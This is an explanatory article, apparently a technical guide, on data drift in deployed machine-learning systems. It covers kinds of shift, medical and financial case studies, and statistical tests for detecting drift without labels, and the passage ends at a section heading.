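# Data drift detection in deployed machine-learning systems and how to test whether a system recognises unfamiliar inputs

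## What data drift is and why it is hard to prevent

Data drift is a change in the data that a deployed machine-learning system receives, away from the data its developers used to build and test it. Developers fit the system to past cases, measure its error on other cases from the same source, and then use it on new ones. The measured error is a good estimate of the error on new cases only while those cases keep coming from that source, and often they do not. When the data drifts, the system usually still accepts the inputs and returns answers in the right format, but more of those answers are wrong.

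An algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania Health System estimates cancer patients' chance of dying and prompts doctors to discuss treatment and end-of-life wishes with them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it became 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die. According to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*, a routine technical check revealed the decline. Ravi Parikh, the oncologist who led the study of it, said the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that a patient needed. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, describes such cases as silent failures. Ordinary software monitoring tracks response times, uptime and error messages, all of which can stay normal while the predictions get worse.

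Continuing to measure a deployed system's error rate requires correct answers, called labels, which tend to come late. A bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a chargeback, and a loan default shows up months after the decision to lend, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out. Teams therefore monitor the inputs instead, but the same paper describes the correlation between input measures and actual loss of performance as weak, which is the central difficulty in detecting drift.

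### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Write x for an input and y for its correct answer. A distribution, written p, is the pattern of how often things occur, so p(x,y) gives the frequency of each pairing of input and answer. It factors in two ways:

p(x,y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Data drift means that p(x,y), the joint distribution of inputs x and answers y, differs between use and the reference data. The reference data is a stored sample, usually from training or validation, that a team compares with incoming data. The joint distribution can be written as a product in two ways. The first, p(x)p(y|x), multiplies how often an input occurs by how likely the answer is, given that input. The second, p(y)p(x|y), multiplies how common the answer is by how often cases with that answer look like x. The kind of drift depends on which factor changed and which stayed the same.

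In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs (which statisticians call covariates), p(x), changes, but the correct answer for any given input, described by p(y|x), stays the same. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software toolkit for checking datasets, gives the example of a vehicle detector that is trained mostly on pictures taken in clear daylight and then used in heavy fog. The correct label for a lorry is the same in fog, but the training data contained few pictures of lorries in those conditions.

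In label shift, the frequency of each label, p(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each label, p(x|y), stays the same. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the documentation of another toolkit, gives the example of a pneumonia outbreak. A larger share of the clinic's patients have pneumonia, but their symptoms are the same as those of earlier pneumonia patients.

In concept drift, the correct answer for a given input changes, so p(y|x) changes. For example, when the psychiatric manual DSM-5 folded Asperger syndrome and related conditions into a single autism spectrum disorder, the correct diagnosis for the same clinical notes changed. In a less clear-cut case, the University of Michigan Hospital had to switch off a widely used alert for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in April 2020 because it was giving false alarms. The pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and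 bacterial sepsis (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*).

Real drift rarely fits just one of these categories, and the categories overlap. In the pneumonia outbreak, the chance of pneumonia given a cough goes up, so p(y|x) changes too, although the disease itself does not. The outbreak still counts as label shift because the disease is known to cause the symptoms, so p(x|y) should stay the same while p(y) changes. Knowing this helps a team choose a repair. The team can adjust the system's outputs for the new base rate if nothing else has changed, but it needs new labels if what the inputs mean has changed.

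The term "data drift" also has no settled meaning. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) uses it only for changes in the inputs, as a synonym for covariate drift. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* (Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues, 2024) uses it for both covariate shift and concept drift. A buyer of a "data drift detector" should ask which sense the seller means, because a tool built for the narrower one may be unable to detect concept drift.

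### How a change in the base rate spoils good predictions

Label shift does harm in a way that is easy to miss, but arithmetic can show it. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity (it is positive for 90% of people who are ill) and 90% specificity (it is negative for 90% of people who are well). It is given to 1,000 people, first in a group where 10% are ill and then in one where 2% are.

| Per 1,000 people | 10% ill | 2% ill |
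|---|---|---|
| Ill, test positive | 90 | 18 |
| Well, test positive | 90 | 98 |
| Well, test negative | 810 | 882 |
| Ill, test negative | 10 | 2 |
| Share of positives that are right | 50% | about 16% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

If a share π of people are ill, the share of positive results that are correct is sensitivity × π divided by (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)). The same test is 90% accurate in both places, but a positive result is correct half the time in one and about one time in six in the other. Tracking accuracy alone would not reveal this change. Counting positive results, which requires no labels, would give a team some sign of it, because they fall from 180 to 116 per thousand.

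The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to rank more than five million veterans by their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) used past records to recalculate the scores from 2016 to 2020 with the original formula. Over that period, the share of all ranked veterans who were admitted or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Among the top-ranked tenth, whom the system flags as high-risk, that share fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and the researchers estimated that false positives rose by 18,288. Accuracy did not change notably.

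Kolla and colleagues also counted 19 inputs that shifted markedly, many of them records of clinic visits, telehealth and laboratory tests, which the pandemic had disrupted. But when they retrained the algorithm without the inputs they suspected, the drift was no smaller. The fall in the base rate explains why. The system always flags a tenth of the veterans, and at both ends of the period it caught a little under half of the true cases. If that catch rate stays fixed and the base rate falls to 3.0%, about 14.4% of flags are correct, which accounts for nearly the whole decline. This does not establish pure label shift, because concept drift could produce much the same totals. If veterans whose health was unchanged stayed away from hospitals in 2020, the correct answer for a given patient would have changed. Kolla and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not measure how the link between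 inputs and outcomes changed over time.

### Has the stream changed, or is this input unfamiliar?

When discussing drift, people often confuse two questions. The first is whether this week's data as a whole still comes from the same distribution as the reference data. The second is whether a single input is of a kind that the training distribution does not contain. Such an input is called out-of-distribution (OOD).

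Drift and unfamiliar inputs can occur separately. In the medical test example, every patient is ordinary, so checking patients one at a time would not reveal that the clinic now serves a healthier population. According to DataEval, a handful of bizarre images among thousands of normal ones will hardly change any statistic of the whole batch. The model may still make a confident mistake on each of them. A batch test addresses the first situation by comparing a group of incoming inputs with the reference data. An OOD score addresses the second by giving each input a number that is meant to rise as the input becomes less like the training data.

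Batch tests usually report a p-value, the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the observed one if chance alone separated the two samples. The team sets a threshold beforehand, often 0.05, and raises a flag when the p-value falls below it. The threshold is also the false alarm rate the team accepts, meaning the share of cases without drift that are flagged anyway. At 0.05, a daily test on data that never drifts will raise about 18 flags a year. A p-value also doesn't measure the size of a difference, so given enough data, a test will return a tiny p-value even for a difference too small to matter.

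For single inputs, the detector flags any input whose OOD score exceeds a threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs it flags. Researchers commonly summarise a detector's performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random OOD input above a random familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC covers all possible thresholds, it doesn't show how many false alarms a particular threshold will produce. As with the medical test, the share of flags that are correct also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If 2% of inputs are unfamiliar, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will be right in about one flag out of six.

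### Where drift comes from

Some of the mismatch between training data and real inputs exists from the first day, because no finite sample covers the whole operating domain, the written description of the conditions and inputs for which a system is meant to be used. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report for the US Air Force, says that training data should be sound, meaning that each example is a legitimate input, and complete, meaning that the examples cover everything that might come in. Completeness is much harder to achieve, because data on rare events is hard to collect and data on events that have not happened yet can only come from simulation.

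A system can perform worse when it is moved to a new site. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* gathers published examples from medicine. A system for diagnosing cataracts was more than 98% accurate in a pilot study but less than 89% accurate in a trial across several Chinese hospitals. A model of rheumatoid arthritis outcomes had an AUROC of 0.91 at the university hospital where it was developed and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital.

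Conditions also change after a model is built. The spread of statins lowered the risk of heart disease, which made older risk formulas less accurate. People also change their behaviour, sometimes for financial reasons. After the US government introduced new billing codes for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold (effectively overnight, according to Finlayson and colleagues), and recorded mortality among these patients fell. Much of this was a change in how cases were recorded, but a model trained on diagnosis codes has no other information about the disease.

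Instruments change too, and a model can depend on them in ways its developers never intended. One hip-fracture detector relied heavily on the make and model of the X-ray scanner, although its only input was the X-ray image. A commercial melanoma detector lost up to 40% of its specificity when a doctor had drawn on the skin with a surgical marker. In both cases, the patients and the correct diagnoses had not changed.

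Changes to upstream software deserve more attention than they get, because they can alter a model's inputs completely and all at once. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, studied 21,877 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital that replaced its record-keeping system in 2008. Heart rate was item 211 in the old database and item 220045 in the new one. A model trained on the old raw items therefore stopped receiving heart rate as item 211 and had never been trained on item 220045. The AUROC for predicting death fell by as much as 0.29, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Earlier studies of the same records could not have detected this because the public version disguises the dates to protect patients, so researchers had mixed all the years together for training and testing.

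The fault can be simpler than a new database. A failed table join, in which software matches two sets of records wrongly and leaves blanks, will also look like a change in the population. The upstream supplier may also be another company. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how developers using OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 noticed changes in its coding style and its handling of instructions, although no update had been announced. Complaints on a developer forum revealed the change about a week after it began, and no monitoring alert had fired.

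Finally, a system's own decisions alter its later data. A lender that uses a model to reject applicants never learns whether they would have repaid, so the next training set contains only people accepted under the previous model. Naveed and colleagues list such feedback loops among the hazards of production systems. The mechanism is clear, but its effect is harder to measure than that of a database migration, which has a known date. Systems can also change how their users behave. Some studies of computer-aided mammography found that radiologists did worse with the software than without it, apparently because they relied on it.

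### Why no method can guarantee good performance after a shift

A longer list of causes might suggest a longer list of precautions. There is, however, a mathematical limit on what precautions can promise. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, considered an algorithm that receives labelled examples from the old situation and unlabelled inputs from the new one, and must produce a rule that works in the new one. They examined three assumptions that might make this possible:

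- The old and new inputs are similar, in the sense that the rules under consideration can barely tell them apart.
- Some single rule among those under consideration has low error in both situations.
- The change is a covariate shift, so no input changes its correct answer.

Earlier work had shown that a rule learned from old data can work on new data if the two sets of inputs are similar and some single rule works well on both. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift combined with only one of these two conditions is not enough. For every algorithm and any sample size, there is a case that satisfies the assumptions but where, with probability at least one half, the learned rule is wrong on at least half of the new inputs, which for a yes-or-no question is no better than tossing a coin.

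The construction uses closely spaced points on a line, numbered in order. The old data fall on the odd points, which are all labelled 0, and the new data fall on the even points. Because the two sets interleave, any rule that cuts the line in one place treats them almost identically, so the inputs count as similar. Covariate shift also holds, trivially, because no point belongs to both sets and so none can change its label. The even points could all be labelled 0 or all be labelled 1. The algorithm receives the same information in either case, so it must return the same rule. Any even point that the rule gets wrong in one case, it gets right in the other, so the two error rates add up to 1 and at least one of them is a half or more.

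A common way to correct for covariate shift is to reweight the training examples so that those resembling the new inputs count for more. Whether this reduces error depends on the labels of the new data. Ben-David and colleagues built two tasks that differ only in those labels. Reweighting cuts the error from 100% to nearly zero in one task and raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the other.

These are worst cases, and real labels seldom alternate from one point to the next. Adaptation plainly works in practice, for animals and people as well as for machines. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, a later paper by Ben-David and Urner, shows that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples required grows without bound as the range of possible inputs grows. But most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the new situation, which are easy to collect. Adaptation can still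 succeed after a shift, but the theorem shows that success depends on an assumption about the kind of shift, and that unlabelled data cannot confirm this assumption.

The same argument applies to monitoring. A model that learned from the odd points to answer 0 every time is now always right in one of the two worlds and always wrong in the other. A monitor without labels receives identical inputs in both worlds, so it must raise the alarm in both or in neither. Any label-free detector meant to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones therefore relies on some further assumption, which is worth identifying.

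### What broader data and retraining achieve

Prevention can still help. Broader training data give a system a wider range of examples to learn from, and augmentation does the same artificially, with simulated cases or altered copies of real ones, such as rotated pictures. The National Academies describe this as a cycle of finding and filling gaps, and add that finding them can be very hard. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, noted from earlier experiments that training on a wider range of distortions improves robustness, but that developers must take care that progress on one kind does not worsen performance on another. Neither measure helps much against concept drift, because old clinical notes, for example, cannot reflect a definition that a committee writes later.

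Scheduled retraining deals with changes after they have happened, and how well it works depends on how those changes occur. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tracked models that forecast the processor and memory use of computers. For most machines, the forecast error stayed roughly level over the weeks, with small fluctuations. For a few, it rose suddenly. One machine's error rose sharply in the first weeks of testing before its data returned to their earlier pattern, and another's rose between weeks 20 and 25. A fixed retraining schedule wastes effort on the steady machines, and for the others it may come weeks late or produce a model fitted to a disturbance that has already passed.

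Retraining in response to detected drift can do much better. In *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (2025), researchers applied models for tuning software and finding bugs to programs from collections absent from the training data. Performance could suffer when the new programs differed strongly from the old. The researchers used a detector called Prom to pick out drifting samples, and incremental learning to update the models on new examples. Together, these improved predictions by up to 6.6 times. That is the best result across several tasks, so it should not be taken as typical.

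Retraining can be slow to restore performance after an abrupt change, as it was at the Boston hospital. Nestor and colleagues retrained their models every year on all the data up to that point, but most still failed to recover quickly after the switch to a new database. One type of neural network began to recover after about two years of new records. Clinical knowledge helped more than several years of additional data. Experts grouped the 181 raw measurements into 68 medical concepts, so that items 211 and 220045 both counted as heart rate, and the worst fall in AUROC for predicting death shrank from 0.29 to 0.06. However, this grouping only protects against changes in how a hospital records data.

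Deciding when to retrain is also difficult. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, describe this as an open challenge when labels are unavailable, because only some shifts degrade performance. Each retrained version is a new system that somebody has to evaluate before it goes back into use. Systems that learn continuously are harder to evaluate because they keep changing during the test.

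### No sharp edge to guard

If drift cannot be prevented, a fallback is to find the boundary of the region where the system works and stop it there, but there may be no clear boundary. People who call AI "brittle" tend to have one in mind. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, pointed out that the term implies two things, that a system works well within certain limits and that it breaks readily beyond them, and he doubted both.

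He doubts that systems are reliable enough even inside the boundary. The best image classifiers of the time still misclassified more than 1% of pictures of the kind they had trained on. A system that handles ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to meet even the lowest aviation safety level he lists, one failure in a thousand hours.

One experiment tested how neural networks handle images outside their training data. It took 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and degraded them in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening, brightening and patches covering part of the picture, each at ten strengths. Five well-known networks were then run on the results without being adapted. Accuracy mostly fell gradually, though the rate varied a good deal and was sometimes steep. Under one form of blur, it fell roughly in a straight line and then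 levelled off far above chance. Many small patches did more harm than one large patch covering the same area. Two of the networks held up comparatively well against changes of brightness and two others against noise, so no single measure of distance from the training data applied to all five networks, even though they did the same job.

Lohn used published results to compare the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2 with human listeners. On clean recordings of people reading aloud, the system got 5.15% of words wrong and the listeners got 5.83% wrong. With Indian-accented speakers, the error rates were 22.89% and 22.15%, respectively, and in real background noise they were 21.59% and 11.84%. Noise reduced the system's accuracy more than the listeners', but neither's accuracy collapsed.

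The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than "AI is not brittle". All ten distortions are covariate shifts, which change the picture but not its correct label, and Lohn designed them to increase gradually. Other changes, such as the renumbering of a database column, happen all at once. A gradual decline in average accuracy can also hide abrupt failures on individual pictures, which matter to anyone relying on a single prediction. If the system starts to misclassify each picture at a different level of blur, its average accuracy over a thousand pictures will still fall gradually.

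Even so, the point about boundaries holds for many ordinary changes, such as weather, wear and lighting. When performance declines gradually, someone has to choose the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and moving it to miss fewer failures causes more false alarms, and vice versa. Lohn also doubted how useful such a boundary is on its own. A car without a steering wheel cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger when an input looks strange; it has to swerve or stay in lane. He proposed that certifiers grade conditions from in-distribution through near and somewhat OOD to very far OOD, estimate how often each will occur, and set an acceptable failure rate for each.

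## Comparing batches of incoming data with reference data

A team can check whether recent inputs still resemble the reference data, even if there is no sharp boundary between inputs the system can handle and those it can't. The team collects a batch of inputs, reduces each input to a few numbers, and runs a two-sample test, which statistically compares the batch with the reference data and yields a p-value. There is often a separate result for each number, so the team combines the results and then compares the outcome with a threshold. The check does not require correct answers for the new inputs.

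### From raw inputs to a few numbers

A larger batch can reveal a smaller change, but it takes longer to fill, and the system keeps answering in the meantime.

Tables such as loan applications need little preparation, because each column already holds a number or a category. Images need more, because even a greyscale picture of 200 by 200 pixels consists of 40,000 numbers, too many for most tests to handle well. Teams can compress such pictures with principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of pixel values that vary most, or with an autoencoder, a neural network that is trained to reduce an input to a short list of numbers and rebuild the input from it. They can also use the numbers that a model they already have computes internally for each picture. For text, Seldon recommends embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents a passage, because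 the raw characters are a poor guide to its meaning.

If the compression step learns from data, it should be trained on examples that are not in the reference data. Otherwise it may fit the reference examples too closely, and the detector will then report the ordinary difference between training examples and new ones as drift.

### Testing one number at a time

Banks commonly monitor their credit-scoring models with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts the reference data into bins, such as income bands, and compares the share of cases in each bin with the share in the new batch. If qⱼ is the reference share of bin j and pⱼ is the new share, then

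PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the bins. A bin whose share has stayed the same adds nothing, and a change in either direction adds a positive amount.

Suppose the reference data fall equally into two bins. If the new batch splits 70/30, PSI is 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5) − 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5), which is 0.067 + 0.102, or about 0.17. If the batch splits 75/25, PSI is 0.101 + 0.173, or about 0.27.

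Whether 0.17 counts as a significant change depends on the limit used. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the limit at 0.2, so the 70/30 batch passes and the 75/25 batch does not. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) quotes a limit of 0.25. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2025) quotes 0.10, which both batches exceed.

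None of these limits accounts for sample size. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) explains how to do so. If samples of n and m cases come from the same distribution and are sorted into r bins, PSI × nm/(n + m) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom. With ten bins, this product exceeds 16.9 by chance only 5% of the time. With 100 cases in each sample, PSI must therefore exceed 0.34 to be significant at the 5% level, and it exceeds 0.2 by chance in about a third of comparisons. With 10,000 cases in each sample, a PSI of 0.0034 is significant.

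PSI also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one sample but not the other. *Harbormaster* (2026), which describes a system for detecting anomalies at sea, avoids this by treating every share as at least one in a million. The result then depends on this minimum. A bin that held 1% of the reference data and is now empty adds about 0.09 to PSI with that minimum, but only about 0.05 with a minimum of one in ten thousand. Ba recommends switching to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a related measure that stays finite.

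The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. Let F(x) be the share of a sample with values at or below x. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two samples' shares:

D = max over x of |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of each sample at or below each value, and its statistic, D, is the largest gap between those shares. For example, if 40% of the reference patients and 55% of the new ones are aged 50 or under, the gap at 50 is 0.15. With 100 values in each sample, D must reach about 0.19 to be significant at the 0.05 level. With 10,000 in each, about 0.02 is enough. The test only makes sense for values that have an order. For categories such as diagnoses, teams can use Pearson's chi-squared test, which compares the count in each category with the count expected if both samples had the same mix.

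Large samples cause problems here too. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagined a bank whose customers were 50% male when it built its model and 50.5% male at review, with 100,000 customers each time. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.0015, so it flags a change that few bankers would care about. PSI for the same change is 0.0001, a thousandth of the strictest limit above. *Harbormaster* ignores statistically significant but tiny changes by combining the two measures. It flags a variable if its PSI is at least 0.25, or if its PSI is at least 0.1 and the KS p-value is below 0.05.

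### Testing many numbers together

Tests that compare one variable at a time can miss a change in how variables relate to each other. Suppose half the patients in the reference data smoke, and those same patients have a cough. If half the patients in a later batch smoke but the other half have a cough, the shares of smokers and of coughing patients are unchanged, so neither test raises a flag.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the numbers jointly. It relies on a kernel, a formula k that gives a high value for two similar inputs and a low value for two dissimilar ones. A common choice is exp(−d²/σ), where d is the distance between the two inputs and σ controls how quickly the similarity fades with distance. Then

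MMD² = mean k(reference, reference) + mean k(new, new) − 2 × mean k(reference, new)

Each mean covers all pairs of different inputs of that kind. If both samples come from the same distribution, a new input resembles the reference inputs about as much as it resembles the other new ones, so the terms cancel, apart from random variation. If the distributions differ, inputs resemble their own sample more than the other sample, and MMD² rises.

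To get a p-value, the software pools the two samples, divides the pool at random many times, and counts how often a random division gives an MMD² at least as large as the MMD² of the original samples. This is slow because two samples of 1,000 inputs contain about two million pairs. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) describes a variant that needs no random divisions. For large samples, it needs much less computation and loses only a little power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference.

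A team can also train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. It labels the reference inputs 0 and the new inputs 1, trains this domain classifier on half of each sample, and tests it on the other half. If the samples come from the same distribution, the classifier can do no better than guessing. With 100 held-out inputs, 61 correct answers would be significant at the 0.05 level. The classifier also ranks the inputs by how confidently it assigns them to the new batch, so a person can check the top-ranked inputs to see what has changed. However, the method uses half the data for training and needs a new classifier for each new batch.

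If a team tests each number separately, it has to combine the p-values into one decision about the batch. Ten independent tests at the 0.05 level would raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of batches without drift. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so the team would flag the batch only if at least one p-value fell below 0.005. When the numbers are related, as they usually are, this can push the false alarm rate well below the intended 5%, so the test misses more real drift. Some teams instead limit the expected share of flags that are false, which is less strict. Both corrections cover only a single batch, so false alarms still accumulate as the team tests more batches.

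### Testing the model's own outputs

A classifier reduces each input to a few numbers, the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Black-box shift detection runs the two-sample test on these outputs, so the team does not need to know how the model works inside. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) developed it for label shift in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. They describe a model that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. For months it finds pneumonia in about 0.1% of patients, then one week in January it finds it in 5%. The model has not changed, so its inputs must have changed.

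Under label shift, the outputs also show how much the proportions of the labels have changed. In the earlier example of a medical test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, if a share π of people are ill, the expected share of positive results is 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.8π. If 18% of results are positive, then 10% of people are ill, and if 11.6% are positive, then 2% are ill. Each positive rate corresponds to exactly one value of π, unless the test is positive equally often for ill and healthy people, in which case the rate is the same for every π.

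When there are more than two possible answers, the confusion matrix C takes the place of the sensitivity and specificity. Its entry in row i and column j is the chance that the model answers i when the correct answer is j. If q(y) lists the new frequencies of the correct answers and q(ŷ) lists those of the model's answers, then

q(ŷ) = C q(y)

If the matrix C is invertible, this equation can be solved backwards, so two different sets of label frequencies can never produce the same output frequencies. Lipton and colleagues proved that, in this case, the distribution of outputs changes if and only if the distribution of labels does, provided that the drift is pure label shift and every label that occurs in use also occurred in training. This holds even if the model is biased or inaccurate, although a better model makes a change detectable from fewer inputs. In a trial on pictures of handwritten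 digits, the method performed nearly as well as a test that had access to the true labels.

The proof covers only label shift. A new X-ray machine may change the model's outputs even though the patients are no sicker than before, or it may change the images without changing the outputs.

### How well the tests work

Later work often starts from the comparison in *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018). The study used two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and simulated ten kinds of shift. Some added noise at one of three strengths, and others rotated, moved and enlarged the pictures by one of three amounts. Others removed many pictures of one class, made small changes calculated to fool the classifier, or combined several alterations. The researchers set the share of affected pictures at 10%, 50% or 100%, took batches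 of 10 to 10,000 pictures, and repeated each trial on five random splits of the data.

| Share of simulated shifts detected, by batch size | 10 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities, KS tests | 19% | 51% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, KS tests | 3% | 41% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 45% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier's final answers, chi-squared test | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
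| Domain classifier | 1% | 28% | 51% | 67% |

KS tests on the classifier's softmax probabilities did best overall, even though most of the shifts were not label shifts. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate tests with a Bonferroni correction did about as well as the joint test with MMD. Testing only the predicted classes worked much less well, presumably because a shift in the images can make the classifier less sure without changing its predictions. The domain classifier did poorly on small batches but caught up on larger ones.

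Detection rates varied widely around these averages. With batches of 200, the best method detected 83% of the large shifts and 18% of the small ones. With 10,000, it detected all the large shifts but only 54% of the small ones. When only a tenth of the pictures were altered, it detected 28% of shifts with batches of 200 and 66% with 10,000. These rates depend on which shifts the researchers chose, so a hospital or bank should not expect the 79% rate on its own data.

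The tests also detected a difference between the official MNIST training and test sets, without any simulated shift. Researchers generally treat this split as random. Many of the test images that the domain classifier ranked as most distinctive were sixes. On inspection, the training sixes leaned slightly further to the right, and the test sixes were more open and better centred. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

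The difference was real, but the researchers checked and found that it did not harm the model's accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) likewise reports four tabular datasets on which MMD and several other detectors found a clear shift that did not notably harm accuracy. To test whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new batch and measuring the model's error on them. This requires some labels, but far fewer than checking the whole batch.

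### Learned kernels and pretrained features

Researchers have since worked on both the kernel and the numbers that go into it. The standard kernel depends only on the distance between two inputs, wherever those inputs lie. In *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) instead learned the kernel with a neural network trained to maximise the power of the test. They showed that a domain classifier amounts to a special case of this method trained for accuracy instead of power, and that training for power works better.

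Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *DUAL*, learned several kernels at once. Combining the strongest kernels may not work best, because two of them may pick up the same difference, and the second then adds little. In one of their trials, five kernels chosen at random from a set of twenty sometimes had more power than the full set. Their method therefore favours kernels that differ from one another, then drops those that do not help. It had more power than four earlier tests, including deep-kernel and automated machine-learning ones, to distinguish real MNIST digits from computer-generated ones, and ImageNet photographs from those in ImageNetV2, a later collection meant to match ImageNet.

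Other changes are simpler. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) rescales MMD and reports that this increases the test's power with each of four kinds of kernel. *Low-Rank Thinning* (2025) reduces the computation needed for kernel tests by compressing the samples first.

Learned kernels have the same drawback for monitoring as domain classifiers, because they must train on some of the new data to learn what distinguishes it. Zhou and colleagues set aside half of theirs for training. That may be acceptable for a batch of thousands, but a batch of fifty would have only 25 examples left for the test. A pretrained network leaves the whole batch for the test, because it has already learned its features (the numbers it computes from an input) from other data.

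Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues compared several such networks on medical images in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (MICCAI 2025). The best were self-supervised, meaning they had learned from unlabelled images. A network trained for a particular diagnosis keeps the information relevant to that diagnosis and may discard the rest, including signs of a new scanner. Surprisingly, a self-supervised network trained only on ImageNet's everyday photographs sometimes detected shifts better than one trained on the relevant kind of medical image.

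They also found that the output test and the feature test were good at detecting different kinds of change. On batches of 1,000 chest X-rays, the feature test (MMD on the ImageNet network's features) detected every change in the mix of scanners or of male and female patients, but only 65% of changes in how common pneumonia was. The output test was better at detecting changes in how common pneumonia was, but its average detection rate across the three kinds of change was only 60%. Together the two tests detected nearly all the changes. This qualifies the good result for output tests in *Failing Loudly*, which used simple images and many crude alterations.

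Ready-made drift detectors also vary in how well they work on small batches. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained a classifier on one collection of aerial photographs and applied it to another, where its accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. They then gave batches of 16, 32 and 64 photographs to detectors from two software libraries. Most detectors did better with larger batches. The Cramér-von Mises test (a relative of the KS test) did well even with 16 photographs, while a detector based on the Hellinger distance caught few shifts until the batches were larger. The detectors' ranking also depended on the classifier and on the new collection. Their measure, the share of shifted batches flagged, doesn't show how often a detector raises false alarms, so a team should also run its chosen detector on batches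 without drift.

### Telling label shift from covariate shift

A team cannot tell from a drift flag alone what to repair. Adjusting the model's outputs for a new base rate suits label shift, but it can make the model's probabilities much less reliable if the cause is a new scanner. Roschewitz and colleagues developed a method that distinguishes between these two causes without labels for the new images. They call label shift "prevalence shift", after the medical term for how common a disease is.

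The method works as follows:

1. Run the KS tests on the model's outputs and MMD on the pretrained features, and combine all the p-values with a Bonferroni correction. If there is no flag, stop.
2. Estimate from the model's outputs how common the disease is in the new batch.
3. Draw a new sample from the labelled reference data in which the disease is equally common.
4. Compare the features of this adjusted sample with those of the batch. If the difference has disappeared, the cause was label shift.
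5. If a difference remains, there is covariate shift. Now compare the outputs. If they differed before the adjustment and no longer do, label shift is present as well.

Suppose pneumonia rises from 4% to 20% of a clinic's chest X-rays. The model's outputs and the features both change because more of the images show diseased lungs. Both differences should disappear if we compare the new X-rays with a reference sample in which 20% of patients have pneumonia. If the clinic has also bought a new scanner, the features will still differ.

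The researchers tested the method on chest X-rays from Spain, mammograms from the United States, and retinal photographs from three countries. They created the shifts by changing the mix of patients, scanners or sites in existing collections. With 500 images per batch (250 examinations for the mammograms), it correctly identified label shift in 91% of cases on average, covariate shift in 87%, and mixtures of the two in 75%.

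Step 4 treats the absence of a significant difference as proof that nothing else has changed, so in a small batch a subtle change of scanner could be classified as pure label shift. The estimate in step 2 assumes that diseased lungs look the same as before, which is untrue when the scanner has changed. This is probably one reason why mixtures were the hardest case. The method also cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, because both count as covariate shift. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding records such as scanner model and patient age to separate the two.

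### Where batch tests break

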